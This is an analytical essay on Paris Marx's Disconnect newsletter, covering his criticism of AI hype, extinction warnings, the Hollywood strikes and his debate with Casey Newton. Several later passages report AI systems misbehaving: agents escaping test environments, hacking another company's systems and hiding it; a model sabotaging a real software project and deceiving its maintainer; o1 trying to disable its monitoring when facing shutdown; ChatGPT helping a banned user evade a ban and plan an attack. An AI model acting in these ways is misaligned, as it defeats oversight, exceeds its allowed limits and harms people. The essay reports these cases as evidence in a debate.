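# Paris Marx's Disconnect Newsletter and Its Commentary on AI

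## What Disconnect is and how its writing on AI began

The Canadian critic Paris Marx has written Disconnect, a newsletter about the technology industry, since February 2023. He covers Elon Musk, the power of the largest American tech companies and the harm their products do. Since the first month he has also covered generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images, audio or video from patterns in large amounts of data. He thinks the companies oversell what these systems can do but expects employers to use them against workers anyway.

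Marx started writing about tech in 2015 on the blog Radical Urbanist. In 2020 he launched the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, where he interviews a new guest every Thursday. His book *Road to Nowhere* (2022) attacks Silicon Valley's plans for transport, and *Hyperscale* (2026) is about the data centers behind the AI boom. In the newsletter, he writes essays arguing his own views and recaps other people's reporting. The newsletter and podcast overlap somewhat. The newsletter's *Hollywood* archive includes an interview from December 2023, and one of Marx's main arguments about AI came to the newsletter from a podcast guest.

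### Readers, money and two departures from Substack

Marx started Disconnect because, after seven years as a freelancer, he had had enough of pitching, fighting for his perspective and chasing payments, as he wrote in *Welcome to Disconnect* on the social network Mastodon. The first month was free, but from March 2023 only paying subscribers got the weekly roundups. By the end of that year he had published 100 posts and gained 9,750 subscribers, according to his year-end post in Disconnect (2023).

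In January 2024 Marx moved Disconnect from Substack, the platform that sent out his emails, to its rival Ghost, after Substack said it would not proactively remove neo-Nazi content. Its growth nearly stopped. Around New Year 2025 he went back, telling readers of Disconnect that he had underestimated how many subscribers Substack's own network brings in. In spring 2025 the web page of his essay *Geoffrey Hinton’s misguided views on AI* (2024) showed over 14,000 subscribers, "hundreds" of them paying. At the end of July 2025 Substack promoted a Nazi publication through push notifications, and Marx left for Ghost again after nine months back on Substack. He explained in Disconnect that the extra growth had not justified supporting the company or giving it 10% of his revenue.

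Under the terms Marx set out for 2025, free subscribers get a weekly piece of analysis. Paying subscribers also get extra essays, a monthly recap of critical tech writing, a quarterly list of forthcoming books and a diary. He was still publishing in November 2026, when he wrote *US midterms delivered a blow to tech’s AI ambitions*.

Marx says openly that he needs the income. This matters a little when reading him because he often asks who profits from a claim about AI, and it is fair to ask the same about his own claims. He promises to reject "what the tech industry is trying to sell us," and his paying readers expect him to do so. Far less money is at stake for him than for the industry, and knowing who profits doesn't settle who is right.

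### David Noble and the Luddites

In his opening essay for Disconnect, Marx set out the theory that runs through his later writing on AI. He argued that tech executives present progress as a single path, which a society can follow quickly or slowly but cannot leave. To counter this view, he cites David F. Noble, a historian who wrote *Progress Without People* and held that technology is political. In Noble's account, owners choose machines to gain power over their employees as well as to raise profits, and managers care most about "staying in control".

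Marx's main example is Uber. He wrote that moving taxi dispatch onto an app was no great invention, and that collectives of drivers could have owned such an app and set their own rates. No venture capitalist would have funded that. Instead, Uber's managers used an algorithm to control drivers, and in some countries they changed what counted as employment, while the company failed to make a profit. Marx treats the losses as part of the evidence because they suggest that control was the real return. An investor could describe the same losses as a bet on later profits, and the example fits both readings.

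Marx also took the phrase "present tense" from Noble. He argued that visions of self-driving cars or cities on Mars distract people from the damage tech companies are doing now. With AI, that damage includes deepfakes, dangerous chatbot advice, surveillance and worse working conditions.

Marx also calls himself a Luddite, a name most people use as an insult for anyone afraid of machines. The Luddites were English textile workers of two centuries ago whose employers used new machinery to undercut their pay. As Marx tells it, they first tried to negotiate, then wrote to Parliament, and only then smashed the machines. He draws on *Blood in the Machine*, a history by the journalist Brian Merchant. An essay on the website of RIT, a university in New York State, follows the same book in concluding that the Luddites had nothing against technology as such. Clothes did become cheaper and the industrial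 economy boomed, while hundreds of thousands of working people fell into poverty. The history therefore supports Marx's view that the machines harmed workers, but it is less clear whether stopping them would have been better for everyone else.

Marx declared 2025 the "Year of the Luddite". His page for new subscribers quotes the tech investor Jason Calacanis, whose verdict was "far, far too cynical", and Merchant, who praised Marx as "part of the Luddite vanguard".

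### What carried over from 2022

Disconnect began in early 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. In 2022, Marx had made his arguments in *Road to Nowhere*, on the podcast and in freelance articles, including one in *Time* that urged readers to look beyond Musk. He returned to those arguments almost immediately in the newsletter. Its first issues covered ChatGPT alongside Musk's boosting of his own tweets, the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX and Microsoft's $68.7 billion bid for the games company Activision Blizzard.

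At first Marx mostly passed on what others had written about AI. In a February 2023 roundup for Disconnect, he recommended an essay by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG. A language model keeps the gist of the web's text but loses the detail, much as a compressed image does with a picture. Because it cannot retain the exact words, it has to rephrase them, which looks like understanding. Marx took a political point from the critic Dan McQuillan, that employers do not need real intelligence from these tools, only something good enough to replace workers or make their jobs insecure. He has relied on that point ever since because it allows him to call AI both overrated and dangerous to workers. He also quoted Papa Reo, a group working to revive the Māori language, which had asked who gave OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, the right to train a speech-recognition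 model on Māori data.

Later that month Marx published an imaginary conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, disclosing in a note at the end that he had made it up. His target was Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist who had written that a long exchange with the real chatbot left him unable to sleep. Marx had the chatbot say that such frightening stories help Microsoft and Google by making a text generator look powerful, which appeals to investors. He compared the stories to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, when Facebook's critics credited the company with something close to mind control. His later essays on warnings of human extinction extend this argument.

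### The Hollywood strikes

American film and television writers went on strike on 2 May 2023. Marx published *The writer's strike is all about tech* the next day, and on 19 May he made the full argument to Disconnect readers in "How Hollywood used the digital transition against workers". Most of that article is about the decades before AI.

Until 1948 the big studios owned cinemas, and they made independent theaters take their bad films along with the good ones. The US government won a case that forced the studios to sell their cinemas. From the 1970s the studios turned to blockbusters, which multiplexes could show on many screens at once with fewer unionized projectionists. In 2002 the studios jointly set a standard for digital projection. Theaters paid $50,000 to $100,000 per screen to convert, plus up to $10,000 a year for maintenance, compared with $1,000 to $2,000 a year for a film projector.

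Something similar happened in production. Digital editing let George Lucas copy actors from one shot of his *Star Wars* prequels into another, or turn a head the other way. Budgets did not fall, because directors shot more footage and wanted more effects. Marx, following the critic Will Tavlin, concludes that executives accept the expense because they can keep changing a film after the shoot. Tavlin discussed this history on the podcast in *Digital Tech Didn’t Democratize the Film Industry* (2022), eight months before ChatGPT came out. Marx carried this theme over to AI more directly than any of his others from 2022.

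Marx wrote that AI is the next step. Executives want to use software to draft scripts and to alter actors' performances without involving the actors. Disney had already signed a deal with James Earl Jones to generate the voice of Darth Vader, and voice actors were finding clauses in their contracts that let clients synthesize their voices, sometimes for no extra pay. "AI isn't democratizing anything," Marx concluded. He had been writing about this since March, when the free opening of his paid *Roundup* (2023) promised a discussion of an animation company that had claimed the opposite.

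Some parts of this history are stronger than others. The projector costs show who gained and who paid. Lucas is an awkward example because power passed to a director rather than a studio. Marvel is a better one because it splits the effects work on a film among many companies, sometimes more than twenty, so none of them has much leverage.

Techdirt's *The Writers' Strike Makes Sense; Their Demands About AI, However, Do Not* (2023) sympathized with the strikers but argued that on AI the union was "only delaying the inevitable". It cited the British print workers who struck against desktop computers in 1986, held out for a year and changed nothing. Hollywood's actors joined the writers in July, and in Disconnect Marx quoted the actors' union president, Fran Drescher, as saying that "the digital age is cannibalizing us". The writers gained more than the print workers had, reaching a tentative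 deal in September. Under it, Fortune (2023) reported, studios must tell writers when material comes from AI and may not credit AI as a writer.

The deal supports Marx's claim that workers can bargain over how a technology enters their industry, though it did not keep AI out. In *Watching the Generative AI Hype Bubble Deflate*, the scholars David Gray Widder and Mar Hicks later called the actors' protections "meager" and thought the fight over AI had distracted from other parts of the negotiation. Marx had doubted that strikes would be enough and wanted the government to step in, as it had in 1948.

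### "Generative AI closes off a better future"

While both strikes were still running, Marx turned from artists' pay to the purpose of art. "Generative AI closes off a better future" came out in Disconnect in August or early September 2023, a few posts before "Apple wants you to believe it will save your life". He built it around the novelist Ursula K. Le Guin's 2014 speech accepting a medal from the National Book Foundation. Le Guin distinguished producing a market commodity from practicing an art, and said that hard times would require writers who can imagine other ways to live.

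Marx argues that AI systems cannot invent a style or a genre and can only produce "plagiarized mash-ups", because companies train them on huge quantities of text and images and they respond to a prompt by assembling pieces that match. He expects companies to use them anyway because the results are cheap and passable. A company can have a machine produce a draft, then pay a person a lower fee to fix it, with no creative control. If a culture comes to rely on such material, he thinks, people will imagine a narrower range of futures. He expects this to suit the people already in charge because, as Le Guin said, resistance often begins in art.

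Marx finds support in Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the first chatbot, ELIZA, in the 1960s and turned against the technology when he saw users treat it as a real conversation partner. Weizenbaum thought computers should be allowed to calculate but not to make judgments, because judgment requires values, which people get from living. Marx applies the same argument to art.

The claim about originality is the weak point. Marx supports it with a comparison to autocorrect, but human artists also learn by absorbing what others have made, so recombination alone doesn't prove that nothing new will come out. The economic argument doesn't depend on that claim. A studio that replaces a risky script with a cheap imitation narrows what audiences see, even if someone else could have used the software to make something original. Marx goes further and suggests that billionaires back AI partly to blunt dissent,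 but he offers no evidence of that motive, and the wish for cheaper content would explain the same behavior.

The essay was among the newsletter's ten most-read posts of 2023, and the British podcast Ten Thousand Posts devoted an episode to it, with Marx as the guest.

### "The ChatGPT revolution is another tech fantasy"

Marx published his broadest attack on generative AI on 27 July 2023, a few weeks before the Le Guin essay. Ten days later, the blog Climateer Investing reprinted its opening as *The ChatGPT revolution is another tech fantasy* (2023), giving the original date and naming Substack as the source. The essay made the top ten for the year. Widder and Hicks cite it, along with work by the AI critics Emily Bender, Alex Hanna and Gary Marcus, to show that some people saw through the hype early. Marx uses "hype" to mean claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence and serve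 those who sell it.

He began the essay in Disconnect by reporting that ChatGPT's web traffic had fallen 9.7% in June, according to the analytics company SimilarWeb. Some people attributed the drop to the end of the school year, but Marx answered that growth had been stalling since March. Even so, one month's fall is weak evidence for his conclusion that the product's reputation was mostly "hot air".

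Marx attributes the AI boom to Silicon Valley's need for something new to show investors when ChatGPT arrived in late 2022. Interest rates were rising, crypto had crashed, and the public had laughed at the metaverse, the virtual world that Meta wanted people to live and work in. He sees a precedent in the 2010s, when the industry predicted that robots would soon take the jobs of drivers, baristas and journalists. Those jobs mostly survived. He quotes the economic historian Aaron Benanav, who found that productivity growth in manufacturing collapsed just when it should have soared. Workers instead got the gig economy and, at Amazon, software that tracked their every move.

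He expected generative AI to go the same way, with bosses using the threat of it to weaken workers who had unusual bargaining power at the time. But the failure of a forecast from the 2010s doesn't mean the next one will fail too. The essay is more convincing about harms that had already occurred. *Time* had found that contract workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour reading descriptions of child abuse and torture to make ChatGPT safer. Artists and photographers had lost control of their work to companies that scraped it from the web. Marx also cited the electricity and water that data centers consume, which later became his main subject.

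Other critics have been more willing to say that AI tools are useful. Molly White, who writes the newsletter Citation Needed, said she was somewhat surprised to find them useful for certain tasks, though she thought this was a poor excuse for how companies build them. Marx conceded much less in July 2023, when he wrote that the technology had not "notably improved" and gave slightly better results only because companies fed it more data and computing power. But better results are still an improvement for people using the product, whatever the cause.

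Near the end he turned to the claim that AI might wipe out humanity. The claim concerns AI that nobody had built, either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most mental tasks, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Marx called such talk a fantasy that tech leaders use to distract the public from labor, environmental and social harms. He tied it to longtermism, the view that decisions now should give heavy weight to the interests of people in the far future. He thought longtermism moves resources from present crises to billionaires' pet projects. He based his case on the motives of the people raising the alarm and said little about whether anyone could build the machines they feared.

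## AI extinction warnings as a distraction from present harms

In May 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the danger he saw in AI. He was known as the "godfather of AI" for his work on neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots, and his warning was widely reported that week. Marx responded within days in *Don't listen to the 'godfather of AI'* (2023). He complained that Hinton worried about machines that might one day outwit people but ignored what AI was already doing. Marx said it was giving employers more power over employees and that officials were using it against marginalized communities.

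Marx has made this argument ever since, most fully in three later essays. He tends to combine three separate claims: that superintelligence is a fantasy, that executives promote the fear of it to steer regulation away from their products, and that attention to extinction leaves less for present harms. Each could be true without the others. For example, executives could exaggerate a real danger, and people could believe in an imaginary one without caring any less about deepfakes.

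### Hinton and the ELIZA effect

After Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield, Marx wrote a short piece about it for the *Toronto Star* and later ran it in Disconnect. This time he offered an explanation of why a distinguished scientist would believe in thinking machines. He returned to Weizenbaum, whose secretary had asked him to leave the room while she typed to his chatbot ELIZA. Researchers now use the term "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to see understanding in a program that only produces human-like text. Marx, following Bender, thinks Hinton has fallen for it. ChatGPT sounds intelligent because its makers designed it to imitate human language, and people who hope to build an intelligent machine are quick to believe they have.

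The ELIZA effect is a good reason not to treat fluent text as proof of understanding, but it doesn't prove that no program will ever understand anything. Weizenbaum also had an advantage over today's researchers because he had written ELIZA's rules himself and knew how little was in them. Modern language models develop their own rules from data, and their makers only partly know what the models have learned.

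Marx also gives a loose account of Hinton's reasoning. He writes that Hinton expects neural networks to work like brains because engineers modeled them on brains. But in May 2023 Hinton told the BBC that digital intelligence was very different from ours, and better in one respect, because many copies of a model can learn separately and share what they learn instantly, as if everyone in a group of 10,000 people knew something as soon as one of them learned it.

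Marx's first essay in Disconnect quotes Hinton's main argument, which he made to *The Guardian*. Hinton said he knew of no case in which a less intelligent thing controlled a more intelligent one, and he asked readers to imagine a machine as far above people as people are above frogs. He said keeping it off the internet would not help, because it could persuade people to act for it. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, reports Hinton's personal estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity after superintelligence arrives. Hinton expects a superintelligence to want to survive and gain control, so he thinks developers should try to give it something like a maternal instinct. A baby controlling its mother is the only example he can think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one.

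Hinton sounds rather like Marx when he talks about the companies themselves. He told Rogelberg that "short-term profits" drive the research for the owners, while the researchers mostly follow their curiosity without asking where it leads. *Fortune* published this in March 2026, after running a version of the article the previous August.

Marx's best evidence against Hinton is an older remark in which Hinton ranked AI's present harms below its other dangers. When CNN asked him in May 2023 about the harms his colleagues were raising, he answered that they "weren't as existentially serious".

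### The superintelligence statement and the Irish deepfake

In October 2025 Marx published "Generative AI is a societal disaster", based on two news stories from the same week. In one, Hinton and others signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be done safely and the public supported it. Other signers included Prince Harry, Richard Branson and the far-right agitator Steve Bannon. Marx called the signers "a varied cast of idiots" and said that even the well-meaning ones were making the industry's fantasies more credible.

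The other story was about a fake news report released days before the Irish presidential election on 24 October. Made in the style of RTÉ, the national broadcaster, it showed Catherine Connolly, the left-wing front-runner, pulling out of the race. Many thousands of people saw it before Meta and YouTube took copies down. Marx thought this was the kind of AI threat that deserved the headlines, though he admitted that nobody could yet tell what effect the video would have. Connolly won with about 63% of the vote, so the video did not come close to costing her the election, though it may have kept some of her supporters at home.

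According to Marx, people like Hinton regard deepfakes as a distraction from the real threat. That was a fair reading of the CNN remark, but it was out of date by then. In the *Fortune* article, Hinton said the misuse of AI by bad actors was "already here" and gave fake videos as an example. As a partial remedy, he suggested that news organizations sign their authentic videos and images so that viewers could check them.

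The essay also misstates a statistic, saying that when people turn to generative AI for news, it misrepresents the story 45% of the time. The figure comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries checked about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. The most common kind was poor sourcing, such as a missing or misleading attribution, which affected 31%. Only 20% had major problems with accuracy, though that is still a bad record for a news source. The BBC itself used the stronger wording in the headline of its press release.

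### Tumbler Ridge

The main example in *The media has the AI threat all wrong* (2026) is graver than any in the earlier essays. On 10 February 2026, a shooter in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home, then five students and a teacher at the secondary school. OpenAI had already banned the shooter's ChatGPT account over violent content. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that some employees were alarmed, but the company's leaders decided not to tell the authorities.

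On 24 September *Mother Jones* reported that the shooter had then opened a second account. ChatGPT gave advice on avoiding another ban, and over eight months it helped plan the attack. Marx published his essay the next day. He noted that OpenAI faced dozens of lawsuits from victims and their families, and another from the province.

Marx writes that OpenAI "could have stopped it". This slightly overstates the facts, because nobody knows what the police would have done with a report. But the company saw a warning sign and kept it to itself, and its product then helped someone the company had already judged dangerous. Marx's point is that this happened without superintelligence.

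However, the case does not count against people who fear worse from later systems. OpenAI tried and failed to make a chatbot that would refuse such requests. Someone worried about extinction would conclude that companies do not reliably control what they sell. A legal duty to report threats of violence would suit both camps.

### Do the warnings crowd out present harms?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the third claim directly in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its immediate harms or emphasized its benefits, and then said how much various risks concerned them. Headlines about catastrophe made people more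 worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which concerned them more throughout.

The warnings do not seem to reduce public concern about present harms. But reading a few headlines in a survey is different from living through weeks of coverage, and Marx mostly criticizes journalists and governments. The experiments did not measure whether the warnings displace other topics from front pages or parliamentary hearings, where space and time are limited.

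The American record doesn't fit well with Marx's claim, in his October 2025 essay for Disconnect, that the superintelligence argument had sent governments chasing a "red herring". In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, but it has passed no law against superintelligence. In the same passage, Marx wrote that governments had also failed to act because they wanted a share of the trillions of dollars going into AI and data centers. That motive would explain weak regulation even without any warnings of extinction.

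### Do executives promote the fear to steer regulation?

Marx made the accusation most directly in the same Disconnect essay, arguing that the industry knew critics were coming and wanted to choose which criticism it faced. He said Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, therefore praised present-day AI and placed the danger in the future, which Marx called "a calculated move".

Other critics made similar arguments. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Hanna and Bender pointed to a 2023 statement on "the risk of extinction from AI" that hundreds of industry leaders had signed. That summer, AI executives made voluntary commitments to President Biden, which Hanna and Bender considered toothless. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), the socialist writer Richard Seymour argued, as Marx had in his imaginary Bing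 conversation, that frightening stories attract investors.

The worry is much older than the products, though. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", ten months before he and others founded OpenAI. Marx partly concedes this in his 2026 essay, where he writes that people in the industry have been "slowly deluding themselves" for more than a decade. People who have deluded themselves believe what they say, so this is different from accusing them of calculation. Marx could answer that Altman exploited a belief that others held sincerely, and he does say that many in the industry were already "primed to believe it", but that would make Altman's 2015 post hard to explain.

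Altman's testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, eleven days after Marx's first essay on Hinton, offers evidence for and against Marx's theory. Altman said that if the technology went wrong it could go "quite wrong", and he proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models. This fits the theory, because a license can protect a company that is already ahead. But Senator Richard Blumenthal then read out the 2015 sentence, suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, and asked about his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs, and he also named manipulation of the coming election as a significant concern. Both answers directed senators to nearer harms, which an executive trying to keep their attention on the distant future would have avoided.

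The industry's spending is even harder to reconcile with the theory. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill aimed at catastrophic harm from the largest models. OpenAI opposed the bill, even though supporting it would have been a way to focus regulators on catastrophe, and the governor vetoed it. In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend against strict AI regulation. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, which also deals with severe harm from the most advanced models. Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, instead gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation.

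A weaker version of the claim fits these facts better. Some executives were happy to talk about extinction when doing so had no consequences for them, then fought laws meant to address the risk. Marx could accept this version without changing much of his argument. It still wouldn't apply to Hinton, who left his job, or to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that the fear inside the companies was "not a marketing stunt".

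### Is superintelligence a fantasy?

Marx has become more certain about this over time. In 2023 he wrote that ChatGPT was not "anywhere near having the ability to think". In 2025 he said there were "very real questions" about whether a computer could ever replicate human thought. By September 2026 he wrote about scenarios that "will never come into being". AI systems improved greatly over those three years, so one would expect his confidence to have fallen.

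Marx also makes the fear sound sillier than it is. He describes a future in which chatbots "gain sentience and go after their creators" and compares it to *The Terminator*. Hinton's argument depends only on a capable system that pursues a goal in ways its makers forbade and cannot stop, whether or not it has feelings.

Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), by Leigh Phillips, recounts how a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents got out of a test environment in the summer of 2026, broke into another AI company's systems and tried to hide what they had done. Their instructions had forbidden them to use the internet. Anthropic and Meta then admitted that their own models had escaped from tests. Phillips grants that the left has good reason to distrust Silicon Valley after crypto and the metaverse, but he points out that the story of the boy who cried wolf ends with a real wolf.

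*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes another case in detail. During a July test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to sabotage a real software project and deceived the person who maintained it. The institute says no harm resulted. When its researchers replayed the scenario, they told the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately, it often described such an attack as harmful.

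The researchers had given the model internet access and switched off its safeguards against hacking, so ordinary users would not have used quite the same system. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their output also stated more often that they were being tested, which makes it harder to know how they would behave outside a test. None of this is close to extinction, but an AI system behaved badly without anyone telling it to, and Marx's comparison to autocomplete gives no reason to expect that.

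In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models being misaligned, or pursuing aims their makers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, which supports Marx against anyone who thinks present models could end the world. However, METR based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. This reassurance will not last if the models keep improving. Marx's "never" needs an argument about what machines can't do in principle, and neither the ELIZA effect nor executives' motives provide one.

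### Bernie Sanders

Marx also directed this argument at an ally, Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont. He published *Bernie and AOC Are Taking On AI* in *The Nation* on 15 July 2026, then reposted it on Disconnect as *Bernie Sanders has AI policy all wrong*. The Disconnect version's subtitle begins "His criticisms are responding to industry hype".

Marx did not object to Senator Sanders's work on data centers. In December 2025, Sanders became the first member of Congress to demand a halt to their construction, and the following March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for one. That same month, Sanders released a nine-minute video in which he questioned Claude about privacy and democracy, and the chatbot mostly agreed with the views his questions implied. Marx thought this showed that Sanders did not understand the technology. In June, Sanders wrote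 in *The New York Times* that AI would "almost certainly" be the most transformational technology in history, and he called for a one-time 50% tax on the stock of large AI companies. Marx replied that a policy designed for a revolution will be the wrong one if the revolution is mostly sales talk. He preferred Ocasio-Cortez, who had warned about chatbot-induced psychosis and worked on legal remedies for victims of deepfakes.

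In September, Sanders went further and introduced a bill with Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Marx criticized the bill on 15 October in an interview on the news program *Democracy Now!*, which Truthout republished as Goodman's *Regulation Should Target AI’s Current Harms, Not Superintelligence Possibilities* (2026). He objected on the same grounds as in his essays, saying that tech companies "want us to believe" that AI could decide within ten years to wipe out humanity, and that this "mix of science fiction and delusion" distracts from the harm that generative AI is doing now.

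Sanders does listen to people from the industry. In Fox News' *Sanders rails against AI*, he cites a symposium he held with Hinton as a reason to take the "science-fiction fear" seriously. But his August letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta relied on recent events (Sanders, 2026). He said that scientists had just used AI to create new viruses and that OpenAI had lost control of a model. He does not trust the companies either. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Walker, 2026) reports that he does not want humanity's future left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs".

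Sanders also doesn't fit the distraction argument well, because he was campaigning on data centers before he began to talk about extinction, and he continued afterward. His bill would restrict the industry even if Marx is right that nobody will ever build a superintelligence. The ban on superintelligence would then have no effect, but the pause on advanced AI would still stop work that companies are doing now.

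## AI hype, tech journalism and what the systems can do

Marx's advice to Sanders depends on the AI revolution being mostly sales talk. He had defended that claim in December 2024 against Casey Newton, a tech journalist who writes the newsletter Platformer. Newton also hosts the podcast *Hard Fork* with Kevin Roose, the columnist Marx had mocked in his imaginary Bing conversation.

Newton wrote Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* shortly after attending a conference in Berkeley, where engineers, safety researchers and others discussed whether AI threatens humanity and when governments should regulate it. He was struck by how little the critics who work on AI had in common with those who write about it from outside. The outsiders, he wrote, mostly hold that AI "is fake and sucks", while the insiders mostly hold that it "is real and dangerous". He sided with the insiders.

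### Newton's evidence

Newton used "real" to mean a genuine innovation that would probably sustain a large and profitable industry, and he limited the claim to generative AI. He first cited ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, although Marx had taken a dip in its traffic in 2023 as proof of a "fragile foundation". Newton also pointed out that tech companies planned to spend about $250 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. He admitted that investors sometimes get a whole sector wrong, as they had with crypto, but thought they were usually right.

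He relied most on a list of things AI had done that year. An Australian bank had halved its customers' losses to scams, a patient with the nerve disease ALS had regained a lost voice, and persecuted Venezuelan journalists were delivering the news through digital avatars.

Newton's main opponent was Gary Marcus, a retired New York University psychologist who thinks language models have built-in limits. Marcus had published questions that OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong, and GPT-4 later answered them all correctly. Marcus replied that newer models often learn the exact published examples and still fail on slight variations. Newton thought the skeptics were "staring at the floor of AI's current abilities" while developers kept extending what it could do. This worried him because more capable systems can do more harm. When OpenAI's testers gave its new model o1 signs that it would be shut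 down, it tried to disable its monitoring 5% of the time.

### Marx's reply

Marx answered in Disconnect the following week. *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* calls the division into two camps dishonest, because AI can both work badly and be dangerous, and some uses are real while others are fake. Newton had partly conceded this when he wrote that Marcus, the best-known member of the first camp, "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly".

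Marx also complained that Newton's examples were overwhelmingly positive and that many of the underlying stories did not support them, though he didn't say which. Newton had said he was discussing generative AI, but his list includes a system that detects tuberculosis from a patient's voice, a recognition task with no obvious need for a chatbot. Even without a few of these items, Newton's argument would still have the 300 million users, whom Marx did not discuss.

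Marx then turned to Newton's record on crypto. Interviewing a crypto investor on *Hard Fork* in January 2024, Newton had said he deeply regretted trying to "keep an open mind" about crypto, since almost everything he wrote about it was irrelevant or concerned schemes that lost people money. Marx thought Newton was repeating the mistake with AI. Newton's record is a reason to read him carefully, but it is weak evidence about AI itself. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, which is critical of the industry, found a lot more substance in AI than in NFTs, the digital collectibles of the crypto boom. AI has also become part of ordinary office work in a way crypto never did. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% used it daily, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees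 Spend Time at Work* (November 2026).

Marx ended with the field's history. The computer scientist John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" to "get money for a summer study in 1956", and the field has swung between excitement and disappointment ever since. The crypto critics Castor and Gerard (2023) had described the same cycle of booms and "AI winters", and added that the products sold as AI share only a marketing label. If so, the failure of earlier products is a poor guide to how well language models will do.

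### How reporters picked up Uber's vocabulary

Marx's larger target was tech journalism, for which he admitted "a certain degree of contempt". He relied on a study by the journalist Sam Harnett of how the press covered the gig economy in the 2010s. Reporters adopted the companies' own words, such as "startup" and "sharing economy". They also let companies describe themselves as "tech", which obscured the industries they were really in. Readers who might wonder about licenses and drivers' pay at a new taxi company probably won't if they hear it described as an app. Harnett concluded that the industry "set the terms of debate" and could leave much of the work to "swooning tech journalists" looking for the next big thing.

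According to Marx, this coverage helped Uber and others erode workers' rights and taxi regulation. He made this point to Newton in 2021, when Newton was wondering whether crypto skeptics had simply reached the age at which people stop wanting to understand new technology. Newton replied that business journalism had not historically started from the question "why is this bad and how can I prove it?" Marx says nobody was asking for that. He also credits Newton with good work, including an investigation into the conditions of Facebook's content moderators.

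Harnett's account is persuasive about language, but it's harder to know how much the language mattered, because Uber also lobbied officials and launched in cities without waiting for permission.

There is some evidence of similar habits in reporting on AI. New Lines Magazine cites a 2018 Reuters Institute study of the British press, in which more than half of the articles about AI focused on new industry products and 12% mentioned Elon Musk. The study predates the excitement over ChatGPT, which *Ask Me Anything* (2026), an article in the *International Journal of Communication*, attributes partly to "an entertaining media spectacle". But reporters can be too close to a company and still be right that its product works, so Marx's criticism of the press doesn't settle his argument with Newton about AI.

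### Other replies to Newton

The political scientist Dave Karpf likes Newton's reporting but thinks he missed why the skeptics worry. Karpf's *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate* describes two ways a technology can go wrong. It can work as intended but have unexpected results at a larger scale, which is roughly what Newton fears, or institutions can come to depend on it before anyone has fixed its flaws.

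Karpf's example of the second is ShotSpotter, a system of acoustic sensors that is supposed to tell police where someone has fired a gun. In 2012 *The New York Times* reported on a surveillance debate that assumed the sensors worked. In 2024 it reported on an audit that found the system wasted New York officers' time. By then police departments had spent millions of dollars on it. Karpf agrees that generative AI works better than ShotSpotter, but its sellers also promise far more. Karpf's argument explains how a product can be dangerous because it "sucks", which makes it the best version of Marx's objection to the two camps.

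Karpf is also least forgiving of wrong predictions that have the most power behind them. In an example he credits to Marx, Karpf argues that Musk was trying to block a public works project when he said his tunneling company would soon make trains obsolete, and that he never built the alternative. Karpf's rule is a sensible way to decide whom to scrutinize, though a powerful person's prediction can still come true. Karpf also admits that AI has repeatedly gone on to do things skeptics said it could not, a concession missing from Marx's reply.

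In *Weighing in on AI Hype and Risk*, Stiefel thought most skeptics belonged in both camps. He also classed Newton's "real and dangerous" position as hype, because people have long used unsupported claims about future dangers to make computers sound impressive. He wanted reporters to say clearly which risks were hypothetical. Some of those risks became less hypothetical in 2026, when AI agents broke out of their test environments.

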